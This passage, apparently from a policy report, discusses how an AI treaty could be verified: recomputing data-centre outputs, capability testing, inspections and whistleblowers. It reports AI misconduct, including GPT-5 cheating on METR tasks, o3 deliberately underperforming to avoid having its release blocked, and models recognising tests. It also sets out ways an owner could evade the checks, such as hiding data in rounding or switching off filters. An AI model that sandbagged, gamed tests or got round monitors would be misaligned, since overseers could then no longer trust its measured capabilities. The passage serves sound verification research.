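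Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) describe such a device in more detail in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. Their device also overwrites spare fields in network messages, where the owner could hide data, with random numbers that both sides generate together. They estimate that a small team of engineers would need a few months to develop a demonstration version.

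Storing the traffic takes a lot of space, because sending a model's answer one token at a time adds about 200 bytes of overhead to each token. At full load, 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second would fill nearly 300 hard drives of 24 terabytes each every day. Cankaya and colleagues still expect storage to be a negligible share of a data centre's costs.

### Recomputing a random sample

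The inspectors next choose some hashes at random and send the list over a one-way cable to a small, isolated computer room inside the data centre. The owner supplies the traffic behind those hashes, along with the model's weights and details of the software. The owner, the inspectors and a third party each have a computer system they trust in the room. Each system hashes the traffic to confirm it is the original, runs the declared model on the request, and compares the result with the answer that left the building. It also checks that the model is on the approved list. If all three systems agree, a short result leaves the room, perhaps only the list of hashes checked.

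Recomputing the answers requires fast AI chips, which neither side can fully trust. In Cankaya's overview, a simple trusted computer sends these chips the request but not the owner's answer, so a rigged chip cannot copy the answer and has to do the calculation.

If the owner cannot produce traffic that matches a hash, it has failed the check. If the traffic matches but the recomputed answer differs, the owner may have run another model, kept poor records or had a technical fault, so the parties investigate. They also investigate if the three systems disagree, in which case no result leaves the room. A rigged system could still leak a little information by failing on purpose, so the parties need to agree in advance how many failures to tolerate. The plan does not specify what an investigation would involve, although much of the plan's deterrent effect depends on it.

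The overview's example is a data centre with 200,000 chips that answers about 17 billion requests a day. If 0.1% of the answers, or 17 million a day, violate the rules, a random daily sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one violation, even though it covers only one answer in almost six million. An owner that limited itself to 1.7 million forbidden requests a day would face a 26% chance of detection on the first day and 95% within ten days, and a single operation of 1,000 requests would almost certainly go undetected.

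### Why honest computers get different answers

Recomputation is complicated because two computers often get different results from the same calculation. They round after each step, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. A computer that keeps three significant digits calculates (1,000 + 4) + 4 as 1,000, since it rounds 1,004 down each time. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010. AI chips add thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip, the software and the *batch size* (the number of requests the chip handles at once).

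The differences are usually tiny. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) measured them in models that turn text into lists of numbers for search. Changing the batch size altered results by about one ten-millionth at 32-bit precision, and by about one ten-thousandth at 16-bit precision on graphics chips. But if two possible next words score 7.3142 and 7.3141, a change in the fourth decimal place can reverse their order and change the rest of the answer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which a model received the same request 1,000 times, with deliberate randomness switched off, and gave 80 different answers.

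Their method avoids this divergence by feeding the owner's finished answer back into the model. At each position, the checker compares the owner's token with the one the model would have produced. Models normally choose tokens partly at random, so the owner must also record the *seed*, the number from which the software generates its random choices. Processing a finished answer is three to five times more efficient than writing one, because the chip can work on all the tokens at once. When the declared model and settings were the ones actually used, more than 98% of tokens matched.

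Karvonen and colleagues then changed one setting at a time on three models, using about a million tokens for each set-up. The table shows how much text they needed to tell the altered set-ups from unaltered ones almost perfectly.

| Undeclared change | Two models with 8 billion weights | A model with 30 billion weights, on two types of chip |
|---|---|---|
| Weights rounded to 4 bits each | 100 to 500 tokens | A few thousand tokens |
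| Wrong random seed | 100 to 500 tokens | A few thousand tokens |
| The model's working memory rounded to 8 bits | 1,000 to 5,000 tokens | Reliably detected |
| Slightly more randomness (a "temperature" of 1.1 instead of 1.0) | A few thousand tokens at most | Not reliably detected |

When the checker used the same type of chip and software as the owner, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the small change in temperature. When the owner also recorded compressed samples of the model's internal numbers, two tokens were enough to detect the 4-bit weights.

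These are good results for a company checking its supplier, but a treaty needs fewer false alarms. At the 1% false alarm rate Karvonen and colleagues used to measure performance, a daily audit of 3,000 answers would produce about 30 false alarms. If 0.1% of the answers were violations, the audit would also include about three real violations, which the owner could dismiss as more numerical noise. Combining many answers reduces the noise, but this works better when the owner always runs the wrong model than when the owner swaps it in occasionally.

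The owner, or a thief inside the company, could also exploit the tolerance for rounding differences to hide information in the model's choice of words. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) found that rounding left the choice open for only about 2% of tokens. In the paper's example, a thief could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in about a day without checks, but would need more than 200 days with them.

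### Matching results to the last digit

Cankaya argues that inspectors need not tolerate any differences between repeated runs of a model. The experiments in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) traced such differences to the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how the owner divides the model among chips, and the batch size, all of which the owner can record. With these fixed, repeated runs were identical to the last digit, except with certain programs for compressed weights, because these programs add numbers in whatever order they arrive.

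The inspectors may not need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor. In one test on part of a model with four billion weights, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate numbers exactly. The program is slow, but Cankaya's estimates imply that a few dozen server processors could recheck 3,200 answers a day from a much larger model.

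Exact recomputation can also reveal work that the owner left out of its records. Suppose the owner must record a hash of the model's internal numbers with each answer. If it claims to process eight requests at a time but secretly adds a ninth, the rounding for the other eight will often change, and so will their hashes. In Cankaya's tests, however, batch size stopped affecting the numbers when a model read more than about 4,000 tokens at once. The content of the other requests never affected them, so the numbers could reveal an extra request but not its subject. *Signed but Steerable* found one 8-bit format in which the content of other requests shifted results by up to 0.03. An owner using such a format would have to keep whole batches for the inspectors.

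The experiments covered only Nvidia chips, and only running models, not training them. Training is harder to repeat exactly because more of its software adds numbers in an unpredictable order. A reader commenting on Cankaya's overview warned that any update could break the match, so owners would have to freeze all their software, which would slow down honest work. Cankaya replied that standard programs for running models already give repeatable results. The reader accepted this but still considered training a serious obstacle.

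### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* could make the isolated room unnecessary. This mathematical technique lets inspectors confirm that a calculation was correct without seeing its private inputs, such as the weights or a customer's message, so their machines would never handle the owner's secrets.

Proving that a model ran correctly takes much longer than running it. A system called zkLLM needed 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 tokens correctly. Without the proof, the calculation takes less than a second. Karvonen and colleagues call such proofs impractical for everyday use, citing an estimate of 18 days for a 2,000-token answer. That estimate assumes a separate proof for every token, whereas Cankaya's overview assumes a single proof for the finished text, which takes about 13 minutes.

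On that assumption, 3,000 proofs a day would occupy 28 chips in a fleet of 200,000. Recomputing the 3,000 texts instead would take one chip less than half an hour. According to the overview, each proof for a model 100 times larger would take only ten times as much computation, but this estimate is extrapolated from models much smaller than the leading ones.

A bigger obstacle is that these systems calculate with whole numbers, so their results differ slightly from those of AI chips. Inspectors would have to either accept an approximate match, with the problems already described, or make the proof imitate the chip's rounding, which is still an unsolved problem. zkLLM also reveals the model's basic design, such as its number of layers. Cankaya therefore treats proofs as a fallback until they mature and would rely on the isolated room for now.

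### Looking for undeclared work

Both methods check work that the owner has declared. A forbidden job whose results stay inside the building might leave little trace on the outer cables. Baker and colleagues therefore treat undeclared work as a separate problem and describe three technical layers that could each address both problems if states fully developed them.

One layer of verification is inside the AI chips, which could use remote attestation to sign a certificate for every job, stating which model they ran and on what inputs. This gives inspectors the closest view of the work, but they would have to rely on the owner's own chips. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in similar security features made by Intel and AMD. Hardware flaws usually cannot be repaired, so states might have to replace millions of chips.

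A second layer uses network taps on the cables between chips and on those leaving the building. Training moves so much data that it would be hard to hide from these taps, but that volume also makes the traffic expensive to record, so inspectors might have to capture short samples at random.

Analog sensors, such as power meters, form the third layer. Suppose a site's 10,000 chips draw 14 megawatts, but the declared work should need only 12.6. The difference is enough to run 1,000 chips on undeclared work, but it could also come from inefficient software. Baker and colleagues list accurately predicting a job's power use as an unsolved problem. If predictions are off by 10%, an owner could hide those 1,000 chips within the error.

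Cankaya adds an optional test for hidden data in a computer's memory. The inspectors fill the memory with random numbers, leaving no room for anything else, then ask for some of them back. A computer can read a number from its own memory in about 0.1 microseconds, but fetching one from another machine takes one or two microseconds, so a late reply suggests something else occupies the space. Filling the working memory of a few hundred chips would take tens of minutes. According to the overview, there is no known demonstration of telling one server's memory from another's over a network.

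Baker and colleagues add three layers that rely on people, including whistleblowers and interviews. They have doubts about all three technical layers, including checks built into chips, but an owner would find it much harder to deceive several independent layers at once.

### A data centre that both sides guard

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes checking this in a neutral data centre that the parties build, maintain and guard together. The computers being inspected would produce hashes of their work, using either security features in the chips or monitoring devices on the network. Their owner would later send the data in encrypted form to the neutral data centre, where other computers would confirm that it matched the hashes and check whether it complied with the rules. The inspectors could keep some of their tests secret so that the owner could not prepare for them.

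Cankaya prefers a room in each of the owner's data centres because secrets then never leave the site, even in encrypted form. But both sides have to guard many rooms, and a leak from any one of them could expose a model's weights. A neutral site is easier to guard, but it would hold secrets from several countries and be an obvious target for spies.

The Initiative also suggests a way to prevent some violations. When an owner finishes training a model, the hardware could encrypt it with two keys, one from each side. The owner could not use the model until it had passed the tests and the inspectors had released their key. For new models, this would remove the time between a violation and its detection, but it would also let a rival government delay a valuable product.

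According to the Initiative, rules for computations in data centres are not verifiable today but would be after five years of serious effort. It thinks that engineers might build and install monitoring devices separate from the chips within several months, but that redesigning the chips would take years.

By late 2026, researchers had tested several parts of such a system. Karvonen and colleagues had released their checking software and used it on companies that host an open model. The UK's AI Security Institute had run confidential tests with Anthropic, using security features in existing chips. Stock exchanges already record network traffic for regulators, and the Frankfurt exchange uses 60 devices to do this.

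The larger parts were less advanced. In June 2026, Cankaya and colleagues had only simulated their network device in software. The simulation handled 39 megabits a second, about 2,500 times too slow for a typical data centre link, but they argue that existing network equipment already does similar work at full speed. The isolated room was still a design, and engineers had yet to show that the parts would work together against a government trying to defeat them.

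### Changing the settings around a model

Even if the weights match, the owner may be using them in a forbidden way. For example, a treaty might let a company run a cybersecurity model on five conditions: the model's instructions limit it to the company's own networks, its only tool is a vulnerability scanner, a person must approve each scan, a filter blocks finished attack programs, and the company may not train the model further. Further training would probably take hours or days, but the company could change any of the other four settings in minutes.

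The model reads its instructions as text before each request. If the company deletes the line about its own networks but declares the old text, recomputed answers will differ wherever that line mattered. If it declares the new text, its hash will not match that of the approved version. Users' messages are harder to control, because a user could tell the model that a foreign network belongs to the company, and no list of approved texts can cover everything a user might type.

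A change of tools may be harder to detect. The model uses a tool by writing a command, which a separate program carries out and returns the result as text. A new tool normally needs a description in the model's instructions, which auditors would see. But the company could keep the scanner's name and replace the program behind it with one that breaks into the networks it scans. The model could still write the same command, and the recomputation would match. Auditors could find the attack if it travels over a monitored cable and they happen to sample that traffic, but if the program runs on a computer elsewhere, they would see only an ordinary command to scan. The treaty would therefore have to cover the computers that run the tools.

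Recomputation is least useful for checking permissions, the setting closest to an autonomy limit. When the model outputs a request to scan a network, the software around it either waits for a person's approval or runs the scan immediately. The model receives the same scan result either way, so its recorded text can be identical.

Auditors would have to look for a separate approval message in the traffic. If 1,000 approvals in an hour each arrived within a fifth of a second, a script almost certainly sent them. A script that waited twenty seconds each time would be much harder to tell from a person, a problem that auditors of drone attacks also face.

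Filters are often small models that read requests and answers and block some of them. Switching one off does not affect any answer it would have let through. If one request in 10,000 would trigger the filter, a random sample of 3,000 has a 26% chance of including one. An agreement could require the owner to declare each run of the filter as a separate job, so that inspectors could spot missing runs. Inspectors could also send requests that the filter should block, as long as the owner could not recognise them as tests. But if the filter runs outside the monitored area, the taps record answers before it acts, and inspectors cannot tell from these records whether the filter was on.

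Further training changes the weights, so recomputing outputs with the declared weights can expose it. Karvonen and colleagues found that slightly altered set-ups often still produced the same token more than 95% of the time. Training on a narrow subject might change even fewer tokens on other subjects, so a statistical check could miss it until the sample included that subject. With exact recomputation, a single different token would be enough to expose the training. If no token differs, the answer is the same one the approved model would have given.

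The company could also leave every setting unchanged and use the approved model for a forbidden purpose, which Cankaya considers the hardest violation to detect. Detecting it requires judging what each conversation is for, a task the plan gives to AI "inspector agents" in the isolated room. Readers of the overview objected that these agents would raise too many false alarms. If an agent wrongly flagged 0.5% of 3,000 legitimate requests a day, the parties would have 15 false alarms to resolve daily, and the company could hide a real violation among them. Resolving an alarm might also mean showing a customer's messages to a human inspector, which the isolated room is meant to prevent.

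## Testing a model against a capability limit

Rerunning a sample of a data centre's work can show which model produced it, but not how capable the model is. If an agreement says that training must stop once a model reaches a certain level of skill at cyberattacks, somebody has to measure that skill. Testers do this through a *capability evaluation*, in which they give the model tasks, mark its work and compare the score with the limit.

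### What the parties would have to agree on

Suppose a treaty limits how well a model can break into computer networks. The parties need tasks, such as 200 practice networks with known weaknesses, and a way to score them. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI tests, points out that evaluators have a lot of freedom in deciding what a higher score means. One model might pass 60% of the tasks on finding weaknesses and 60% of those on exploiting them. Another might pass all of the first kind but only 20% of the second. Both average 60%, but if the two steps are independent, the first model completes 36% of attacks and the second 20%.

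Small choices in scoring can also decide whether a model complies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a software task can take a person before the model's success rate falls to half. METR bases the human times on successful attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that taking failed human attempts into account raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. If a treaty capped the horizon at 24 hours, a model that METR had measured at 18 hours would comply, but the alternative method would raise its horizon to between 23 and 26.5 hours, which could put it over the cap.

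Test scores also vary by chance. A model that succeeds 45% of the time in the long run has about a 13% chance of scoring above 50% on a test with 100 tasks, so a compliant state could appear to violate a 50% limit. With 1,000 tasks, the chance is below 0.1%.

The parties also have to agree on how hard the testers will try to draw out the model's best performance (*elicitation*). They also need proof that the tested model is the one in use, which hashes or recomputation could provide. Scher and Thiergart note that developers often modify a model between giving it to outside testers and releasing it, so the treaty would have to specify how large a change requires a new test.

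### Why a low score proves little

A test score is a lower bound on what a model can do. If the model breaks into 120 of 200 practice networks, it can break into at least that many, whatever the testing conditions were. Testers still have to rule out memorised answers and tricks that fool the marking. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) mentions many cases of OpenAI's GPT-5 cheating during METR's evaluation.

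A failure is much harder to interpret than a success, because the model might have succeeded with better instructions, more tools, more computing time or further training. The UK AI Security Institute's test "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. In results the Institute published in early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens and about 16 with 100 million. Under a treaty limit of 12 steps, whether the model complied would have depended on how many tokens the test allowed.

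Tools can make a similar difference. In July 2025, the AI company xAI reported that its Grok 4 model answered 25.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, without tools. With web search and the ability to run code, it answered 38.6%. A version that ran several copies in parallel reached 44.4%.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, studied this effect in up to 12 models on seven tests. They gave the models between ten and a thousand times the usual number of tokens and let them submit answers repeatedly. On several tests, including some in mathematics and cybersecurity, scores kept rising well beyond the usual budgets. Newer models usually did better at large budgets, so a test with a fixed budget may understate the capability of each new generation by more than the last. McFadyen and colleagues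 recommend reporting scores across a range of budgets. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, testers know they have not found the maximum.

Negotiators could set the limit below the level they consider dangerous, as a safety margin for models that score higher with more computing. If ten times as much computing raises scores by about 60%, and they consider 16 steps dangerous, they could set the limit at ten steps in a test with 10 million tokens. But the margin is based on today's methods, so a better way of organising the model's work, published a month after the test, could raise scores enough to eliminate it.

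Testers would like an upper bound, a level of capability that the model cannot exceed. They can try to get one by setting tasks so hard that failing them would be reassuring. METR (2026) tried this with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, using 38 of its hardest software tasks, but the model did too well on them to establish a bound. METR still judged, partly from past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic, that the model was likely unable to fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. Five months later, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

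Evidence from outside the test can help. For a 2026 progress report, METR considered public information about AI's real-world performance and "noteworthy absences of evidence". If a model could do the work of a whole research department, for example, somebody would probably have noticed the results. Scher and Thiergart suggest that intelligence agencies could look for similar signs in other countries, but warn that two important uses, cyber operations and AI development itself, may be hard to see from outside.

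The treaty could also let testers train the model further before testing it. For a model that took 10^26 operations to train, an allowance of 1% would be 10^24 operations, or about three days on 10,000 chips. If the model still scored below the limit, the inspectors could report that a skilled team with that much computing power had failed to raise its score above the limit. This is more useful than a score alone, though it still depends on the team's skill and effort. The owner's engineers know the model best but want a low score. Engineers from a rival would want a high score, but the owner will be reluctant to let them train its model.

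### Volkswagen's diesel software

Regulators have dealt before with a manufacturer whose product met a limit only during tests. US rules limited the harmful nitrogen oxides in the exhaust of Volkswagen's diesel cars to 0.043 grams per kilometre. Regulators checked this in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers through a published sequence of speeds. The car's software monitored the steering, speed, running time and air pressure. It ran the pollution controls at full strength when these matched the laboratory test and cut them back on the road.

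In 2013, engineers at West Virginia University fitted portable measuring equipment to two Volkswagens and a BMW and drove them on ordinary roads. They were working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group. The Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit (roughly 0.6 to 1.5 grams per kilometre), and the Passat 5 to 20 times the limit. Both had met the limit in a California state laboratory. The BMW generally met it on the road too, so the equipment or driving conditions were unlikely to explain the Volkswagens' results.

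After the measurements exposed the discrepancy, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions. It began a recall in December 2014 to update the software, but California's regulator tested updated cars and still found excessive emissions. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators had refused to approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

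The deception worked because Volkswagen knew exactly what the official test looked like. Inspectors of an AI model could therefore test it unannounced, in normal use. Scher and Thiergart suggest repeating earlier tests through the interface customers use. Inspectors could open ordinary accounts and mix test tasks with everyday requests. If the model solved 40% of 200 tasks in the official test but 60% of 200 equally hard tasks sent through those accounts, a gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in 10,000.

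The road test is harder to copy for dangerous abilities. A diesel car emits exhaust on every trip, but a model's ability to break into networks becomes visible only when someone asks it to do so. Such requests are conspicuous, and a filter may block them. A government's most capable models may also have no outside customers, in which case inspectors could not test them through an ordinary account.

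Inspectors could instead examine work that the model has already done. If a data centre keeps sealed records of its traffic, they could select real jobs at random and have them graded in the isolated room. The owner could not have prepared the model for these jobs as a test, because they were not sent as one. If a model failed to break into any practice network in the official test, but inspectors found records of it breaking into a harder one, the official score would clearly be too low.

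### Models that recognise a test

AI models may learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to build that ability into their software. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that leading models can distinguish tests from ordinary use, and that larger models are better at it in several families of open models. In one case, an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment, meaning whether it pursues the goals its developers intended, because the model's outputs so often mentioned that it was being tested. The paper cautions that some evidence of test recognition may reflect the format of the tests.

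A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) warns that this can lead evaluators to overestimate or underestimate the property they are measuring. For a capability limit, the main worry is deliberate underperformance, known as *sandbagging*. In September 2025, OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research reported that OpenAI's o3 model had intentionally answered some questions wrongly in an artificial scenario where a high score would have prevented its release. A real capability limit would create a similar situation, because a high score could block a model's release.

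A model that recognises a test will not necessarily underperform in it. METR concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 was unlikely to be strategically underperforming, based partly on an AI review of the model's reasoning. OpenAI's answers to a checklist gave METR more confidence in the measured capabilities. OpenAI, the model's developer, supplied both the reasoning and the answers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that the company's models might have stronger covert capabilities, and recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

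A state could also cheat by training a model to fail capability tests. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues found in 2024 that a little further training often restored abilities they had taught models to hide. This is another reason to let inspectors train the model before testing it. Scher and Thiergart say verification needs proof that testers have drawn out enough of a model's ability, but add that such proof may be impossible for sufficiently advanced systems.

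### What METR could conclude about Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are a good guide to what an outside evaluator can achieve with partial access. In August 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact their review, but it redacted nothing, and they changed no conclusions while Anthropic checked it.

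Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because its models had limited capabilities rather than because of its safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Partial access let them find weaknesses in the argument and make an informed guess, but not show that the models were safe. Their guess also depended on an upper limit to the models' abilities, which is the hardest thing for tests to establish.

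METR then received much more access for a study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. In a treaty, the threshold would be the legal limit, and the parties would still argue over whether anyone had broken it if evaluators found only that a breach was plausible.

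The published evidence would not settle such an argument. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. That reason would apply even more strongly to inspectors from a rival state, whose government may be supporting those developers.

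Anthropic also cooperated willingly. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to its employees', and said it wanted to narrow the gap between what evaluators and the company understood. It had shown METR examples that made its monitoring look worse. A state hiding a violation could leave such examples out, write a false report or keep its strongest model at another site. Scher and Thiergart observe that outside evaluations rely almost entirely on trust that the developer is not working against the evaluators. A hostile government could easily defeat METR's October method, which was to read the developer's own account and judge the argument.

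Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that AI companies do not make standardised safety claims that outsiders could cleanly verify or falsify. A treaty that named a test, a score and a budget would at least give inspectors such a claim to check, even if passing the test proved less than the parties wanted.

### Keeping test questions secret from a rival

If the owner sees the questions in advance, it can train the model to fail them. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the tasks and the limit is 50%. The owner needs to know only a sixth of the questions to bring the score down to 50%. The inspectors therefore have to keep the questions secret from the owner, who is also keeping the model secret from them.

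The United Nations brief describes a way to keep both the model and the test questions private, using the security features of recent chips. The two sides review the testing program together, then run it on one side's model and the other side's questions. Each learns only the final result. There are doubts about the security of these features, and they also had practical limits. Scher and Thiergart reported in 2024 that Nvidia's version worked on only one H100 chip at a time, whereas a model with two terabytes of weights would fill the memory of about 25. Until the chips improve, it would be safer to run the test in a neutral data centre or an isolated room guarded by both sides.

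Each government could write 1,000 questions and commit to them by giving the other government their hashes. On the day of the test, the parties would draw 100 at random from each set, so the sets would last for ten tests if the parties never reused a question. Adding some newly written questions would help reveal theft, since a model would do worse on old questions that its owner had stolen than on new ones of equal difficulty.

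The owner would worry that some questions were attempts to extract its secrets, such as details of how it trained the model. The testing program could therefore release only the total score. A total out of 200 carries less than eight bits of information, compared with 200 bits for a list of which questions the model got right. But an owner who saw only the total could not challenge unfair questions or marking. The test's author could let it examine a few used questions afterwards, if they contained nothing dangerous. A cyberattack test should use invented weaknesses, because a real one that nobody else knew about would give the rival a weapon.

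The testers' methods may be more sensitive than their questions. If an inspector found a way to raise a model's score from 10 steps to 16, an owner who learned the method could use it to make the model more useful for attacks. To avoid this, Scher and Thiergart suggest that the two sides jointly build an "evaluations bot", an AI system that could train and test the model without a foreign inspector handling the model. The bot could keep the testers' methods private and erase its working files afterwards. Both governments would first have to trust the bot, which might be an AI model whose weights neither could read.

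## Combining the evidence and judging compliance

A test score above the limit, a hash that doesn't match or a drone that stops reporting is a reason to suspect a state, but each can have an innocent cause. Before other governments respond, somebody has to collect the evidence, hear the accused state's explanation and decide whether it has broken the agreement.

### Who would inspect

In past treaties, the choice of inspectors depended largely on the number of parties. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, analysed 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015, using a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. In agreements between two countries, the parties inspected each other in 95% of cases. Agreements among many countries used an institution's inspectors 47.4% of the time, about ten times as often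 as agreements between two. Mutual visits are fairly easy for two countries to arrange but harder for a large group, because 100 countries form 4,950 pairs.

These precedents suggest that the United States and China would inspect each other. Baker and colleagues point out that a state may find it easier to trust a third party not to steal its secrets or sabotage its equipment. But a third party might take longer to set up and would lack the major powers' intelligence services. A compromise would be a national verification office that hires citizens of other countries to conduct interviews. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers an agreement under which both countries declare large training runs in advance. A jointly governed secretariat would compare records of chip use with chip inventories, and would request access if something suggested a violation.

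The United States and China would both have trouble staffing such a body. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that neither has an institution with national security authority, access to top leaders, and the expertise to test leading models. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests companies' models under voluntary agreements but cannot control their release. China has no evaluator with clear authority. An international inspectorate would also have to compete with AI companies for staff. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

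Many arms control agreements have no inspectors. Wan and colleagues sorted 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 in the Alva Myrdal Centre's database into four levels of oversight. At the highest level, an independent body can confirm what states report. At the two middle levels, states report on themselves or can only raise concerns with one another. Nearly 40% of the agreements are at the lowest level, which has no oversight.

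States concluded 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START was one of two from the 2010s, and its expiry in February 2026 left the two largest nuclear arsenals without a formal monitoring system. Wan and colleagues conclude that such agreements need rivals who feel highly vulnerable but still have some trust in each other. A count of treaties can't prove that explanation, but an AI agreement with inspectors would clearly go against the recent trend.

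### Resident inspectors at Votkinsk

The INF Treaty allowed unusually continuous monitoring of factories. *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a history on the Federation of American Scientists' website, describes how up to 30 American inspectors could live beside a Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a former rocket motor plant in Utah. For up to 13 years, both groups could watch the gates day and night and patrol the perimeter, but they could not enter the plants.

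The Votkinsk plant had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still assembled the SS-25, which it allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages, canisters and railcars, but the SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long and the SS-25's was 3.07 metres. American inspectors could weigh, measure and X-ray any railcar big enough to hold a banned missile. Eight times a year, they could also pick a missile at random and look inside its canister. If the plant shipped 80 missiles a year, these random checks would have had a 10% chance of finding a single hidden SS-20, so the inspectors also needed the X-rays.

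Inspectors could have the right to be at the plant and still be unable to use their equipment. According to FAS, Soviet officials objected in late February 1990 to the operating and safety procedures for a new X-ray scanner. From 1 March, the inspectors watched one railcar for more than a week while the two governments argued. On 9 March, Soviet officials announced that they would remove the railcar without a scan, and two more missiles left the same day. The inspectors had looked inside the first canister and measured the other two railcars by hand, but had scanned none of them. After a protest from the US secretary of state and five days of talks at the plant, the scanner was working by the end of the month.

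With inspectors always on site, the United States therefore knew immediately that the other side was refusing a check, and there was no gap between visits in which to move a banned missile unseen. Resident inspectors at a data centre could similarly guard the network taps and investigate an alarm within minutes. At a drone factory, they could check that every drone left with a sealed release circuit, but the owner could load new software later. A month-long dispute over equipment would also be far too long when technicians can reprogram a fleet in four days.

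### Why challenge inspections go unused

A *challenge inspection* lets one state demand access to another's suspicious site at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention makes these inspections hard to block, because blocking one takes the votes of three-quarters of the Executive Council, the group of member states that oversees compliance (Trapp, 2019, *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*). The council has 41 members, so an inspection goes ahead if 11 of them decline to block it.

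Even so, no party is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. The Arms Control Association (2021) urged states to "establish a precedent for challenge inspections". The convention's organisation, the OPCW (2025), was still reporting on its readiness to carry one out. In *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020), a disarmament expert asks why, if the United States and its allies knew enough to choose targets, they bombed suspected Syrian chemical weapons sites in 2018 instead of demanding an inspection.

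A government that demands an inspection has to accuse another state of a violation, and it may have to reveal an intelligence source to justify the demand. If inspectors find nothing, the government loses credibility. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that states have not used challenge inspections against violators protected by a great power. Accusing a state is even riskier when the violation involves software, because the accused state may restore the approved program before inspectors arrive.

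Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore propose that unusual data from computing sites should automatically trigger an inspection, so that no state has to accuse another. The treaty might, for example, require an inspection whenever a data centre used 10% more electricity than its declared work needed. A similar rule for weapons could require one whenever more than a tenth of the registered drones failed to report for a day.

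The parties would then argue about the threshold instead of the accusation. Suppose the organisation monitors 500 data centres and checks each one daily. If 0.1% of the checks raise a false alarm, inspectors will make about 180 unnecessary visits a year. A less sensitive threshold could cut the false alarm rate to 0.01% and the unnecessary visits to about 18, but inspectors would miss more small violations. A state could also stay just below the threshold, or set off alarms deliberately until the other parties stopped taking them seriously.

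### Evidence from people

Some violations leave little trace in the data but require many people to keep quiet. Baker and colleagues propose three personnel-based layers: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. Published papers list 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's first Gemini models. But reprogramming the 2,000 drones in the earlier example might involve only 50 technicians, and a general could choose the most loyal ones. AI may also reduce the number of people needed for a secret research project.

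Informants face serious danger because their government may monitor their computers and movements. Encryption may not protect someone whose screen is monitored. Baker and colleagues suggest that employers regularly send relevant staff to a building that the inspectors control. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so that a longer conversation would not identify an informant. Employees could also compare their employer's declarations with what they know. For example, an engineer who trained a model in April would notice if the employer declared that the chips had only run finished models that month.

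Scher and Thiergart recommend guaranteeing asylum to whistleblowers and holding interviews in neutral places. Asylum may not be enough for someone whose relatives have to stay behind. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that interviews have a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets inspectors question staff. It also suggests that leaders publicly declare secret AI development a serious offence, even when a superior orders it. Still, Baker and colleagues think it is unclear how effective interviews are, because that depends on how well the people involved can lie.

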